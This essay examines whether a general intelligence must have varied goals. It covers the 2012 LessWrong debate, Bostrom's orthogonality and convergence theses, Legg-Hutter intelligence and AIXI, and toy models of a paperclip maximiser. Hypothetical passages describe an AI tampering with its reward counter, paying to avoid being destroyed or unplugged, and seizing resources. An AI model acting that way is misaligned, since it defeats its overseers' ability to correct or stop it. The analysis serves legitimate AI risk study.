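# Must a general intelligence have varied and complex goals? The argument and its bearing on narrow and general AI risk

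## The claim, where it comes from and the terms it needs

In the debate over the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), some people claim that a general intelligence must have varied and complex goals. They think a mind able to do almost anything must also care about many things, such as the future, planning and its own survival. On this view, a machine that wanted only paperclips would have to be narrow, good at a few tasks and helpless outside them. Their opponents think one simple goal is enough for a mind of any ability, because a capable agent will plan and protect itself to achieve that goal.

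The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. Writers on AI risk use it to show how a very capable system could do enormous harm while pursuing a goal nobody would call evil. If general intelligence always came with varied and complex goals, no such machine could exist, and the example would be much less persuasive.

### The exchange of April 2012

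A short version of the dispute took place in April 2012 on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk. David Dalrymple (davidad), a doctoral student at Harvard, had posted a lecture on his plan to simulate a roundworm's nervous system, and a commenter called XiXiDu asked how he saw the risks of technological progress. In *Why I Moved from AI to Neuroscience*, davidad (2012) replied that he was "just not worried about AI risk". He did not believe that one can "factorize intelligence from goals", meaning separate the part of a mind that works things out from the part that holds its aims, and then put in any aim one likes. If someone gave a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) a compulsion to make paperclips, he expected it to put the compulsion on hold while it developed mining, manufacturing and space travel, and never to spend everything it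 had on paperclips. He thought it might also remove the compulsion from itself.

XiXiDu asked davidad whether he meant that intelligence is tied to complex goals, and davidad answered, "Essentially, yes." He doubted that anyone can define the goals of an arbitrary entity, except in the trivial sense that its goals are whatever it ends up causing. He thought that intelligence was tied to causing complex effects.

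That last step, from goals to effects, is weak. A machine that covers a continent with mines, foundries and power stations has complex effects whatever its goal is. People who believe in the paperclip maximiser expect such effects from it, so complex effects can't show that the goals behind them are complex.

davidad had a better argument from the human case. People don't divide neatly into a part that is intelligent and a part that holds the goals, and he pointed to akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement) as a sign of how fragile the notion of a goal is. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter, accepted the observation but not the conclusion. He replied that evolution doesn't produce neat designs, so the lack of this separation in humans is only weak evidence about what someone could build on purpose.

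Wei Dai conceded more. He agreed that nobody then had good arguments for separating intelligence from goals, "at least not in a strong sense", but thought there could still be reason to worry about AI without them. He cited Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, for the idea that human values are complex and fragile. If so, most ways of building a general AI would probably fail to give it those values, and a more powerful design would make the consequences worse. This argument doesn't depend on the AI having a single goal, such as making paperclips, because an AI with many goals could miss human values just as badly.

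JGWeissman thought observation was enough to show that an existing intelligence can take on new goals. People have used their evolved intelligence to build cars, play chess, program computers and fly to the moon, though their ancestors' environment trained them for none of these. The commenter Vaniver asked whether people pursued these goals as steps toward something else (instrumental goals) or for their own sake (terminal goals). JGWeissman said that the line is hard to draw in humans and that his point held either way. Vaniver disagreed, because he thought the question was whether the higher-level goals are arbitrary.

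Vaniver seems right about this. An engineer who designs cars for the salary and the respect of colleagues shows that human intelligence can take on new subgoals, but doesn't show that it would work equally well with a new ultimate goal. JGWeissman later admitted the difficulty, writing that he would have liked to give examples with clearly terminal values, but that humans were the only general goal-achieving systems available and it is notoriously hard to say what they ultimately want.

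Vaniver then restated the claim in its sharpest form, as a "model of davidad's view". On this model, varied and complex goals are part of what makes an intelligence general. People could make a narrow AI that cared only about the number of paperclips in the universe, but to make a general one they would have to make it also care about the future, planning and existential risk (the risk of extinction or some comparably final disaster). The result might be a thriving interstellar civilisation of artificial minds that worships paperclips and uses them as money. davidad's own version was looser than Vaniver's restatement and relied more on what a mind would do to its own goals over time.

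JGWeissman replied that a paperclip maximiser would control resources and improve its predictions, but that it would do so because this would produce more paperclips. He called these "effective instrumental values, not lost purposes". A lost purpose is something an agent keeps pursuing after it has stopped serving its original end. Vaniver took the reply as agreement, but JGWeissman did not, and they went on to argue over whether a universe controlled by such a machine would count as dead.

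### Ability, goals and utility functions

Some of the confusion in the thread arises because "narrow" can describe either a system's abilities or its goals. From here on, general intelligence means the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones. Narrow ability is competence at only one kind of task. A narrow goal is a final goal that concerns only one quantity, whatever the system's abilities. Nobody disputes that narrow ability and a narrow goal can go together, as they do in a chess program. The paperclip maximiser of the thought experiment has general intelligence and a narrow goal. The dispute is about whether a system can have both, so calling the maximiser a narrow AI because of its goal assumes that it can't.

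A final goal (called "terminal" in the 2012 thread) is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to achieve another goal. The test for telling them apart is whether the agent would still want the thing if it no longer helped to achieve another goal. Someone who saves money only to buy a house, for example, stops saving after inheriting one. Vaniver relied on this test when he wrote that cars are not the point of human society, and that people would abandon them, as they did the horse and buggy, if cars stopped serving their purposes.

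The same test separates Vaniver's view from JGWeissman's. Suppose a paperclip maximiser reaches a point where nothing it does about the future can add another paperclip. If JGWeissman is right, it then stops caring about the future, but if a general intelligence has to care about the future for its own sake, it keeps caring. Until that point the two accounts predict much the same behaviour, which may be why Vaniver thought they agreed.

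JGWeissman also drew a line between a compulsion and a utility function. He read davidad as allowing that someone could give an AI a compulsion to make paperclips, which the AI would eventually shrug off. He himself was confident that someone could give it a utility function that would make it really optimise for paperclips. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. For the paperclip maximiser, the number $U(x)$ is just the count of paperclips in outcome $x$. When the agent can't be sure what an action $a$ will lead to, it weighs each outcome by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected utility:

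$$EU(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\, U(x)$$

Suppose one plan yields 1,000 paperclips for certain, while another has an even chance of yielding 5,000 or none. The maximiser takes the second plan because its expected utility is 2,500.

A compulsion is one force among several in a mind, and the rest of the mind can resist it or put it off. An agent that chose by the formula would have no other standard by which to judge paperclips pointless. It might still delay making them, but only if the delay led to more paperclips. Even davidad's prediction partly fits this, because he said the machine would never use up its resources since doing so would leave no chance of more paperclips.

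None of this shows that anyone could build a general intelligence that works like the formula. The formula describes a way of choosing, not how to build something that chooses that way. This is where davidad's doubts are strongest. Perhaps real minds capable of general thought never have a separate place for a utility function.

### Bostrom's two theses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the standard statement of the opposing view, *The Superintelligent Will*, in the journal *Minds and Machines* in May 2012, a month after the exchange. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, at right angles to each other, so that an agent's position on one does not fix its position on the other. His examples of final goals are making paperclips, calculating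 the decimals of pi and counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He adds that an AI with goals like these would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. Someone who thinks real intelligence includes wisdom or a sense of what is worth doing will not accept the thesis as it stands. Bostrom sets that richer notion aside. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday. When planning ahead, this man prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom doesn't dispute that, because his argument requires only that the man could still be a superb planner. He treats morality the same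 way. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a system might plan extremely well and still lack the faculty needed to understand them.

This is reasonable for his purposes, since a system's skill at planning determines how much it can change the world. But it limits what the thesis can prove. Someone could accept everything said about Parfit's hedonist and still suspect that an agent can't become a superb planner without acquiring many concerns along the way.

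Bostrom attaches several qualifications of his own, and they don't all bear on the claim about varied goals in the same way:

- A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would take a lot of memory.
- For an agent to "have" a set of motivations at all, they may have to be integrated with the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence.
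- A mind that can modify itself might not stay where it started on the graph. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.
- That a combination is logically possible does not mean that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal, even for people who knew how to build the intelligence.

The points about memory and integration do little to help davidad, because they limit how complex a less intelligent system's goals can be, whereas his claim needs a limit on how simple a highly intelligent system's goals can be. The point about self-modification is more interesting. A desire to be stupid is a special case, since it works directly against intelligence and a desire for paperclips does not, but once minds can rewrite themselves, it is reasonable to ask what else they might discard. The difference between what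 is possible and what is easy to build leaves the most room for his claim, because the usual ways of building general systems might almost never produce a paperclip maximiser even if one is possible.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. JGWeissman's reply to Vaniver relies on the same idea, which he knew as "Basic AI Drives", Stephen Omohundro's name for it. Bostrom credits Omohundro's two 2008 papers as the pioneering work.

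Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for this, and his reason applies rather well to the 2012 thread. The word suggests a psychological pull that willpower can sometimes resist. Hardly anyone would say that people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, even though doing so is useful to people with all sorts of aims. Someone who hears that every advanced AI will have drives toward survival and resources can easily conclude that every advanced AI will value them for their own sake. If an AI pursues them only because they are useful, as people do with tax returns, it could pursue both and still have a single final goal.

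### What davidad thought later

LessWrong now marks most of davidad's comments from the thread as no longer endorsed by him. Many of his posts on the site between 2022 and 2024 are about making AI safe, and in a comment collected in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies* he gives his own plan for doing so only about a 30% chance of working in time. He explained his change of mind in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, a January 2026 conversation published by Vals and davidad. The 2016 victory of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, over the champion Lee Sedol had convinced him that dangerous strategic ability could develop without wisdom, or any sense of what matters beyond "a very narrowly scoped goal". The paperclip maximiser came to seem more coherent to him than it had in 2012. By 2026 he had grown hopeful about language models and was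 "tempted to unretract" the old comments. AlphaGo is a somewhat strange reason for him to have changed his mind, since it could only play Go, and nobody in 2012 had denied that a system with narrow ability could have a narrow goal. It does show that a system can be very good at strategy without anything resembling wisdom, at least inside a game with fixed rules.

### Four readings of the claim

"General intelligence involves varied and complex goals" can mean at least four things, and the commenters of 2012 moved between them without saying so.

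The claim can be read as a definition, under which a single-minded system doesn't count as general, however much it can do. Vaniver's wording, in which varied goals are "part of" general intelligence, suggests this reading. Nobody can refute a definition, but this one offers little reassurance, because a machine that could outplan all of humanity to make paperclips would be just as dangerous if everyone agreed not to call it general.

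The claim can also be that an agent with only one goal would act incompetently because it would fail to look ahead or protect itself. Both sides already agree that a capable agent needs many instrumental goals, meaning goals it pursues as means to something else. They disagree about whether some of these must also be final goals, which the agent cares about for their own sake.

Some of what davidad wrote is about how a mind's goals could change over time. A mind might start out wanting only paperclips, think about itself, and end up wanting something else. He expected a superintelligence to remove its compulsion, and he made a further argument about the risk a paperclip maximiser runs when it creates improved successors. He never marked that comment as retracted. A person could accept that the orthogonality thesis holds when a machine is first switched on and still believe that simple goals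 don't last. Under Bostrom's convergence thesis, however, most agents have a reason to keep their final goals.

The remaining reading concerns how minds become general. Learning to cope with a wide range of situations may require several drives, or produce them as a by-product. An anonymous commenter in the thread argued that if making paperclips had mattered most for our ancestors' survival, people would now find paperclips profound and would hate to lose the desire to make them. But the same commenter conceded that evolution had left humans with conflicting goals, some of which work against reproduction. That seems to support davidad, because a process that selected for reproductive success produced minds that want many other things. Nesov's warning applies here too, since human evolution may be weak evidence of what engineers will get.

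Different evidence bears on each of these readings. One convincing case of a highly capable agent with a single final goal would refute the claim about competence, but it would barely affect the claim about learning, since such agents could be possible and still very rare. If every general system trained so far turned out to have many drives, that would matter a great deal for forecasting, but it would not show that a single-minded one is impossible. The report therefore tests each reading in turn, starting with the definition.

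## Being able to pursue many goals and having many goals

If general intelligence includes varied goals by definition, then a system with only one goal can't be general, however much it can do. The best-known formal definition of machine intelligence doesn't require varied goals. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) compared a range of definitions, most of them by psychologists, and condensed them into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this into a formula, which shows exactly where goals come in.

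### Legg and Hutter's measure

In their set-up, the environment responds to each of an agent's actions with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player notices after a while and changes its guess.

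The agent's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all possible environments, with more weight on the simple ones:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the score, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.
- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
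- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
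- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of description.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A specialist that earns the full reward in the 10-bit environment and nothing elsewhere scores $2^{-10}$, or about 0.001. A generalist that earns half the reward in all three scores about 0.079, roughly 80 times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. They rank it below a crude program that records how much reward each action has earned after each observation and usually repeats the best one.

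The formula has no term for the agent's final goals. The environment, $\mu$, determines what earns reward and therefore what counts as success. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent but rejected this because it would limit each agent to one goal. They write that with a reward signal, the goal is fixed in one sense, since the agent always wants reward, and flexible in another, since the reward can come from winning a game or solving a puzzle. They compare this to training an animal with treats. A dog that wants only treats can still learn many tricks. An agent can therefore get a high score whether it has one final goal or twenty, provided it works for the reward.

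A highly intelligent paperclip maximiser might ignore the reward signal and score badly. Its ability would show in its score only where collecting reward helped it make paperclips. A low score can therefore mean either that an agent lacks ability or that it does not pursue the goal the environment sets.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg and Hutter among its authors, still uses the measure as the formal background for its own informal definitions. It uses "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that performs at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. This definition also sets a standard of performance without any condition on what the system wants.

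The weights are the part most open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. But some weighting is unavoidable. The no-free-lunch theorem shows that if every possible goal over a finite set of options counts equally, no search method does better on average than blind guessing. Most of those goals are gibberish, such as having every atom in the universe at one particular spot. Calling a system "general" therefore always involves a choice about which tasks matter. People can reasonably disagree about that choice, but changing how much each task counts would not bring the agent's final goals into the formula.

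### AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter set out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, giving simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation and reward, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, so hypotheses that predicted badly become less probable. It then calculates how much reward it can expect over its lifetime from each possible action, assuming it keeps choosing well afterwards, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

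Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI explores when it expects the knowledge to bring more reward later, and stops once it is sure enough of its surroundings. AIXI therefore gets the useful part of curiosity from pursuing reward, without a separate goal of seeking novelty, even though many people would list curiosity among the varied goals that a general mind needs.

Nobody can build AIXI, however, because no program can compute $K(\mu)$ for every environment. Hutter describes a cut-down version, AIXI*tl*, that would outdo any other agent whose program is at most $l$ bits long and takes at most time $t$, but it needs computing time of the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, the factor $2^l$ is roughly 1 followed by 301 zeros.

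AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is itself incomputable. This affects how it would treat its own destruction. Its performance also depends on its starting probabilities. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a bad choice of these can stop AIXI from ever learning to act optimally. For example, it may assign such a high probability to disaster after any departure from a fixed routine that it never tries one.

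The most important limit for the paperclip debate is that AIXI maximises a reward signal, which is an input to the agent and not a state of the world. If someone connected the signal to a machine that counts paperclips, AIXI would try to make the counter read high, and nothing in its design would stop it from tampering with the counter. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) address part of this problem in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They allow goals other than reward by extending AIXI to any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history of actions and perceptions, and they prove that an optimal policy exists. But the utility still attaches to histories, so a designer who wanted more paperclips would have to assign higher utility to histories that indicate more paperclips.

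AIXI is therefore a better counterexample to the claim about definitions than to the claim about paperclips. On a respectable definition of general intelligence, the most intelligent agent possible has a single final goal, but that goal is reward, and the agent can't exist.

### Armstrong's existence argument

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong tries to get from AIXI to agents that could exist. To do this, he informally defines having a goal as reaching similar outcomes from very different starting points. If a system ends up making ice cream whatever its circumstances, then making ice cream is one of its goals. This definition partly answers davidad's complaint that an arbitrary entity's goals are only whatever it ends up causing. Breaking a window isn't the goal of a roof tile that blows off and hits it, because the tile would have missed from a different starting point.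 However, the definition doesn't distinguish final goals from instrumental ones. A system might make ice cream in all circumstances because it can always sell it.

Armstrong defends a restricted version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't cripplingly complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. He starts with any measurable goal. Pairing it with a reward signal and giving that signal to AIXI would produce an extremely capable agent that pursues the goal. He then imagines giving an AIXI-like super-agent, which is not physically possible, the task of designing an AI that could exist in our world and would achieve the super-agent's goal there. If the super-agent can succeed, then the AI it designs is physically possible.

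Armstrong argues that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that, for some goal $G$, no efficient real-world algorithm with that goal can exist. They must then accept that a human society would fail to build one even with huge resources, a million years and a strong desire to succeed, and that no course of training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. They must also accept that a well-equipped society that badly wanted to achieve $G$ could not do so, because Armstrong counts the society itself as an algorithm.

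This argument is strong against anyone who thinks that some goals are beyond the reach of intelligence. It is weaker against Vaniver's version of the claim, that a general mind must care about several things for their own sake. The super-agent wants paperclips, so it will build whatever produces the most paperclips, which might not be a machine whose final goal is paperclips. Someone who wants jars of honey keeps bees, and bees don't care about jars. If the best physically possible paperclip producer needs a dozen final goals, the super-agent will give it a dozen. The example of the motivated society doesn't rule out several final goals either. Armstrong allows that a society's motive might be a threat from some powerful being, and people who work under threat still care about their lives and their children.

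*General purpose intelligence*, an earlier draft that Armstrong posted online, describes a construction that might close the gap. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at nearly anything. If we combine the person and the gunman into one program, its final goal is the gunman's. The gunman part needs only enough intelligence to check whether the other part is making progress. The result is a capable system that aims at one arbitrary thing, but it has a component that wants to survive, and a defender of varied goals could say that this component does all the thinking. Armstrong also suggests taking a dedicated charity worker's goals and replacing "saving lives" with "maximising paperclips", which he admits is more speculative.

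The argument makes it very plausible that something could steer the world toward paperclips with great skill, but leaves open whether that would be its only final goal. Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for AIs that people could build.

### Goal-completeness

Computers offer an analogy for the difference between being able to pursue many goals and having many goals. The 1976 arcade game Breakout ran on circuits made for that game alone. Later machines have a general processor that runs whatever program someone loads. Computer scientists call a system Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. Similarly, a system is goal-complete if it can take an arbitrary goal as input and act effectively to achieve it.

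People are fairly goal-complete, since they can often make progress on a strange objective when given one. Other animals are much less so. On this view, generality depends on which goals a system could pursue. A computer that only ever runs one program is still a general-purpose computer, and a goal-complete system that was only ever given the goal "more paperclips" would still be general.

The analogy is loose. A computation has a correct output, whereas a system can pursue a goal more or less effectively, and the no-free-lunch theorem means that the range of goals needs some limit. A more serious difficulty is that engineers designed computers to keep the program separate from the processor, and davidad doubted that minds can separate goals from thinking in this way. Goal-completeness describes a system that has this separation, but it can't show that general minds will have it.

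### Must a general intelligence be able to doubt its goals?

Some people would not call such a system general. *On the Impossibility of Intelligent Paperclip Maximizers*, a forum post, imagines running every possible algorithm in a simulated Earth and picking the one that makes the most paperclips. The winner could not question its goal, because an algorithm that might decide to stop making paperclips would make fewer of them. The post concludes that the winner would lack doubt, self-reflection, ethical understanding and any sense of its place in the world, and so would probably be a set of special-purpose skills.

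A commenter replied that most people use "AGI" for an AI that can solve many problems in many environments, and that this includes some systems that can't question their final goals. The commenter is right about usage, and Legg and Hutter's definition fits that usage. If people reserve "general" for minds that can doubt their goals, they need another word for a machine that can plan better than everyone but never doubts its goals.

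The post also makes a more interesting claim about ability, that forbidding a system to think critically about one topic would create a blind spot, with unknown effects on the rest of its thinking. In the comments, the post's author predicts that an army of truly general robots would usually beat an army of specialised ones. That may be so, but the argument conflates understanding a criticism with acting on it. A paperclip maximiser could study ethics closely enough to predict what any philosopher would say about its goal, because that would help it deal with philosophers. It would still have no reason to act on their criticism, so its designers would not need to forbid it to think about any topic.

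### When "one goal" is a matter of notation

Whether an agent has one goal or many also depends on how we describe its preferences. Suppose an agent cares about forests and symphonies, and values each new symphony as much as five square kilometres of forest. If $F$ is the area of forest in square kilometres and $S$ is the number of symphonies, its utility function is $U = F + 5S$. We can describe the agent as having one goal, maximising $U$, or two goals, more forest and more symphonies.

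John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that this works very generally. Their theorem applies to any agent whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions:

- The agent can compare any two gambles, even if it is sometimes indifferent between them.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
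- If it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same added chance of C.

For any such agent, there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the gamble the agent prefers. One utility function can cover any number of things the agent cares about, so a saint with consistent preferences has one utility function, just as a paperclip maximiser does.

The notation can stretch further still. Armstrong's draft points out that any agent that makes a finite number of decisions can be seen as maximising some utility function. For someone who lives by strict moral rules, the function could be 1 if they always act correctly and 0 otherwise. Used this loosely, the word "maximiser" rules out no behaviour at all. To say something about an agent, one has to look at what is in its utility function, and people who call a goal "simple" may have any of three properties in mind: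 how many ends it includes, how long an exact description of it would be, or whether more of the thing always counts as better. These can come apart:

| Final goal | Number of ends | Exact description | Is more always better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much reward as possible | one | short | yes |
| As many paperclips as possible | one | long | yes |
| One usable paperclip by Friday | one | long | no |
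| As much forest and as many symphonies as possible | two | long | yes |

"Paperclip" is a short word for a complicated concept. An exact description would have to settle whether a loop of wire too small to hold any paper counts, and whether anything is still a paperclip once there is no paper left. A description in terms of atoms would be very long. Armstrong notes that measuring a goal raises these problems, and he sets them aside.

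The length also depends on what the agent already knows. If it has learned about offices, its goal can refer briefly to a concept of paperclips it already has, but otherwise the goal must describe them in full. This may explain part of the intuition that a general mind must have complex goals, since an agent needs a lot of knowledge to want paperclips in any definite sense. But it can know all about paper and filing without caring about either, and Vaniver's claim was about the number of things an agent cares about.

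### Does a capable AI have to maximise expected utility?

If one popular argument is right, the utility function is more than notation. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and will pay a penny for each swap. They start with cocoa, then pay to swap it for coffee, the coffee for tea and the tea for cocoa, which leaves them with the drink they started with and three pence poorer. According to the argument, any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can be led into a sure loss by a series of trades. A very capable AI would not let people exploit it like this, so it would behave as an expected utility maximiser.

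The argument fails as it stands. An agent can be exploitable in principle but never meet anyone who offers the series of trades that would exploit it. Removing every inconsistency takes effort, which may not be worth the occasional loss it prevents. An agent can also protect itself in other ways, for example by remembering what it has already turned down and refusing to end up with anything worse. People, the standard example of general intelligence, regularly violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions in experiments.

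A weaker conclusion could still hold, for example that developers will tend to correct the inconsistencies that cost them money. But even a sound argument of this type would establish only the form of an AI's preferences. An AI with one goal or a thousand could have preferences of that form, so we can't use the argument to decide between the paperclip maximiser and Vaniver's civilisation. For forecasting, it may be more useful to ask which goals an AI is likely to develop than which formal rule describes its choices. People who expect single-minded machines can't rely on such an argument, but its failure wouldn't refute them either, since an agent with inconsistent preferences could still care only about paperclips.

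### The evidence from human minds

Human beings are the one clear case of general intelligence we can check this against. JGWeissman and Vaniver disagreed about cars, chess and moon flights because they were asking different questions. JGWeissman asked whether arbitrary goals can "be successfully plugged into a general goal achieving system", which is about the ability to pursue many goals. Vaniver asked about the goals people have for their own sake.

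People provide good evidence on JGWeissman's question, because they have taken up an enormous range of tasks that their ancestors never faced and will do most of them for a wage. They provide almost none on Vaniver's question, because nobody has ever given a person a completely new set of final goals and watched what happened. Armstrong lists saints, serial killers, firefighters, conceptual artists and people with extreme compulsions to show how widely human motivations vary, and he argues that people who could build a human-level AI could give it any goal that a human has ever had. The list shows that goals differ a great deal from one person to another, but it doesn't show that a person can have one goal and no others, since even the most obsessive collector gets hungry and lonely.

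davidad thought humans don't divide into a part that thinks and a part that holds the goals, and Nesov replied that this was weak evidence about what people could build. Some neuroscience suggests that davidad's premise is only half true. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a theory by Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, on which the brain consists of a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, mainly the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, starts out with little useful content and builds up a model of the world. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely fixed at birth and supplies the rewards and other signals that train the learner. On this theory, humans learn social deception and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering differs, although their learning subsystems have much the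 same structure.

That resembles the separation davidad denied, except that the steering subsystem has nothing like a utility function with one entry. It rewards food, warmth, play, exploration and social bonding, among many other things. It also has no concept of most of what adults care about. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire feels ashamed, yet no inborn circuit can represent "scientist". Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this with perhaps hundreds or thousands of learned circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular steering signal from whatever the learner is thinking, which links inborn instincts to learned concepts. A brain would need a similar link to value paperclips, since no inborn circuit can recognise them.

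The evidence for the theory is suggestive at best. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where a complicated set of inborn instructions would have to be. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending its own signals to different compartments of a learning centre, whereas a simple reward system would need only one kind. The essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it far from validated in its details, and its author thinks proper tests would take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years. If Byrnes is right, the human brain has a part that sets goals, but what adults want develops from many signals and years of learning, so replacing a single component could not give a person a new final goal.

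## How one goal leads to planning, care for the future and self-protection

A small calculation suggests that an agent with a single goal doesn't need to care separately about planning, patience and caution to achieve it, at least if the agent can do the calculation. Someone who accepts that the usual definitions of general intelligence leave final goals open might still doubt that such an agent would be any good at achieving its goal. They might expect it to start bending wire on its first morning, run out by the evening and fail to notice the person coming to unplug it.

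### A factory that makes nothing for 90 years

Suppose a paperclip maximiser has a factory and exactly 100 years to run it. Each unit of capacity it uses for production makes one unit of paperclips a year. Capacity it reinvests makes no paperclips but grows by 10% a year, compounded continuously. The maximiser cares only about the total number of paperclips at the end.

If it produces from the first day, it gets 100 units of paperclips for each unit of starting capacity. If it reinvests everything until year $s$ and only then produces, its capacity has grown by a factor of $e^{0.1s}$ and it has $100 - s$ years left. Its total output is therefore

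$$N(s) = e^{0.1s}\,(100 - s)$$

To find the best year to switch, we set the derivative to zero:

$$N'(s) = e^{0.1s}\,\big[\,0.1\,(100 - s) - 1\,\big] = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad 100 - s = \frac{1}{0.1} = 10$$

The maximiser should reinvest until year 90, when its capacity will have grown about 8,100-fold, and then produce for the last ten years, making about 81,000 units. In general, it should switch from reinvesting to producing when the time left equals 1 divided by the growth rate.

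The rule also makes sense without calculus. Reinvesting one unit of capacity for a year gives up one unit of paperclips and adds about a tenth of a unit of capacity. With 30 years left, that extra capacity could make about three units of paperclips, so reinvesting is better. With five years left, it could make only about half a unit, so making paperclips now is better. Splitting the capacity between the two uses doesn't help, because whichever use is better for one unit at a given moment is better for all of them.

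| Years available | Years of reinvestment | Output under the best plan | Output from producing at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 27 | 20 |
| 50 | 40 | 546 | 50 |
| 100 | 90 | about 81,000 | 100 |

In the example, the maximiser delays making paperclips only because it wants paperclips. A visitor to the site in year 60 would find mines, foundries and power stations but no paperclips, and could reasonably conclude that the owner cared about industry. davidad took a delay like this as a reason to doubt that paperclips would really govern what a superintelligence did. But in year 90 the maximiser stops all growth at once, whereas an agent that valued growth for its own sake would keep some of it going.

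The same reasoning can explain some curiosity. Researchers who study learning systems distinguish exploitation, using the best method the system already knows, from exploration, trying things that might work better. Suppose a maximiser has a fixed factory that makes one unit a year. It can stop work for a year to do research that has a one in ten chance of doubling its output. With $T$ years left, it can expect $T$ units if it just produces and $1.1\,(T - 1)$ if it does the research first, so research is better when more than 11 years remain. An anonymous commenter in davidad's thread similarly expected a superintelligence to spend a long time on research and thought before making paperclips on a large scale.

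### Would it ever use everything up?

The factory case is also a test of davidad's claim that a maximiser would never turn all its resources into paperclips. When XiXiDu asked whether exploitation ever wins over exploration, davidad answered that it never wins exclusively.

This is wrong if there is an end date. From year 90 on, the factory only produces, and in the last few hours a thorough maximiser would melt down the machines too, because they contain metal and are no longer needed.

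If there is no end date and growth can continue at 10% forever, davidad is right, but only because no best plan exists. A maximiser that switched entirely to production in year 90 would have a fixed capacity from then on, so its total would rise in a straight line. One that always used half its capacity for production and reinvested the rest would grow its capacity by 5% a year, and its total would overtake the first one's in about year 233. So no plan that ever puts everything into production can be the best. But a maximiser that used only a tenth of its capacity for production would eventually overtake the one that used half, and one that used a hundredth would overtake that. A maximiser that followed this reasoning to its limit would reinvest everything forever and make no paperclips.

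In the real universe, growth has limits because, as Bostrom points out, accelerating cosmic expansion will eventually carry all remaining matter out of reach. After that, reinvesting resources adds nothing, and the only reasons to hold any back are repairs and defence. Bostrom also expects spreading through space to take few resources once technology is mature, since one self-replicating probe could start the colonisation of much of the observable universe. A maximiser might then keep a tiny fraction of its resources for probes, repairs and defences and turn everything else into paperclips. That would make davidad's wording correct, but he would have no reason to be less worried.

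### What it would pay for safety

Self-protection can arise without anyone giving the maximiser a fear of death. Suppose the factory can't grow and has no end date, but has a chance $h$ of being destroyed each year. Its expected life is then $1/h$ years, which is 50 years at a 2% risk and 100 years at 1%. The maximiser would therefore give up as much as half the factory's capacity to halve the risk, since half the output for an expected 100 years equals full output for 50.

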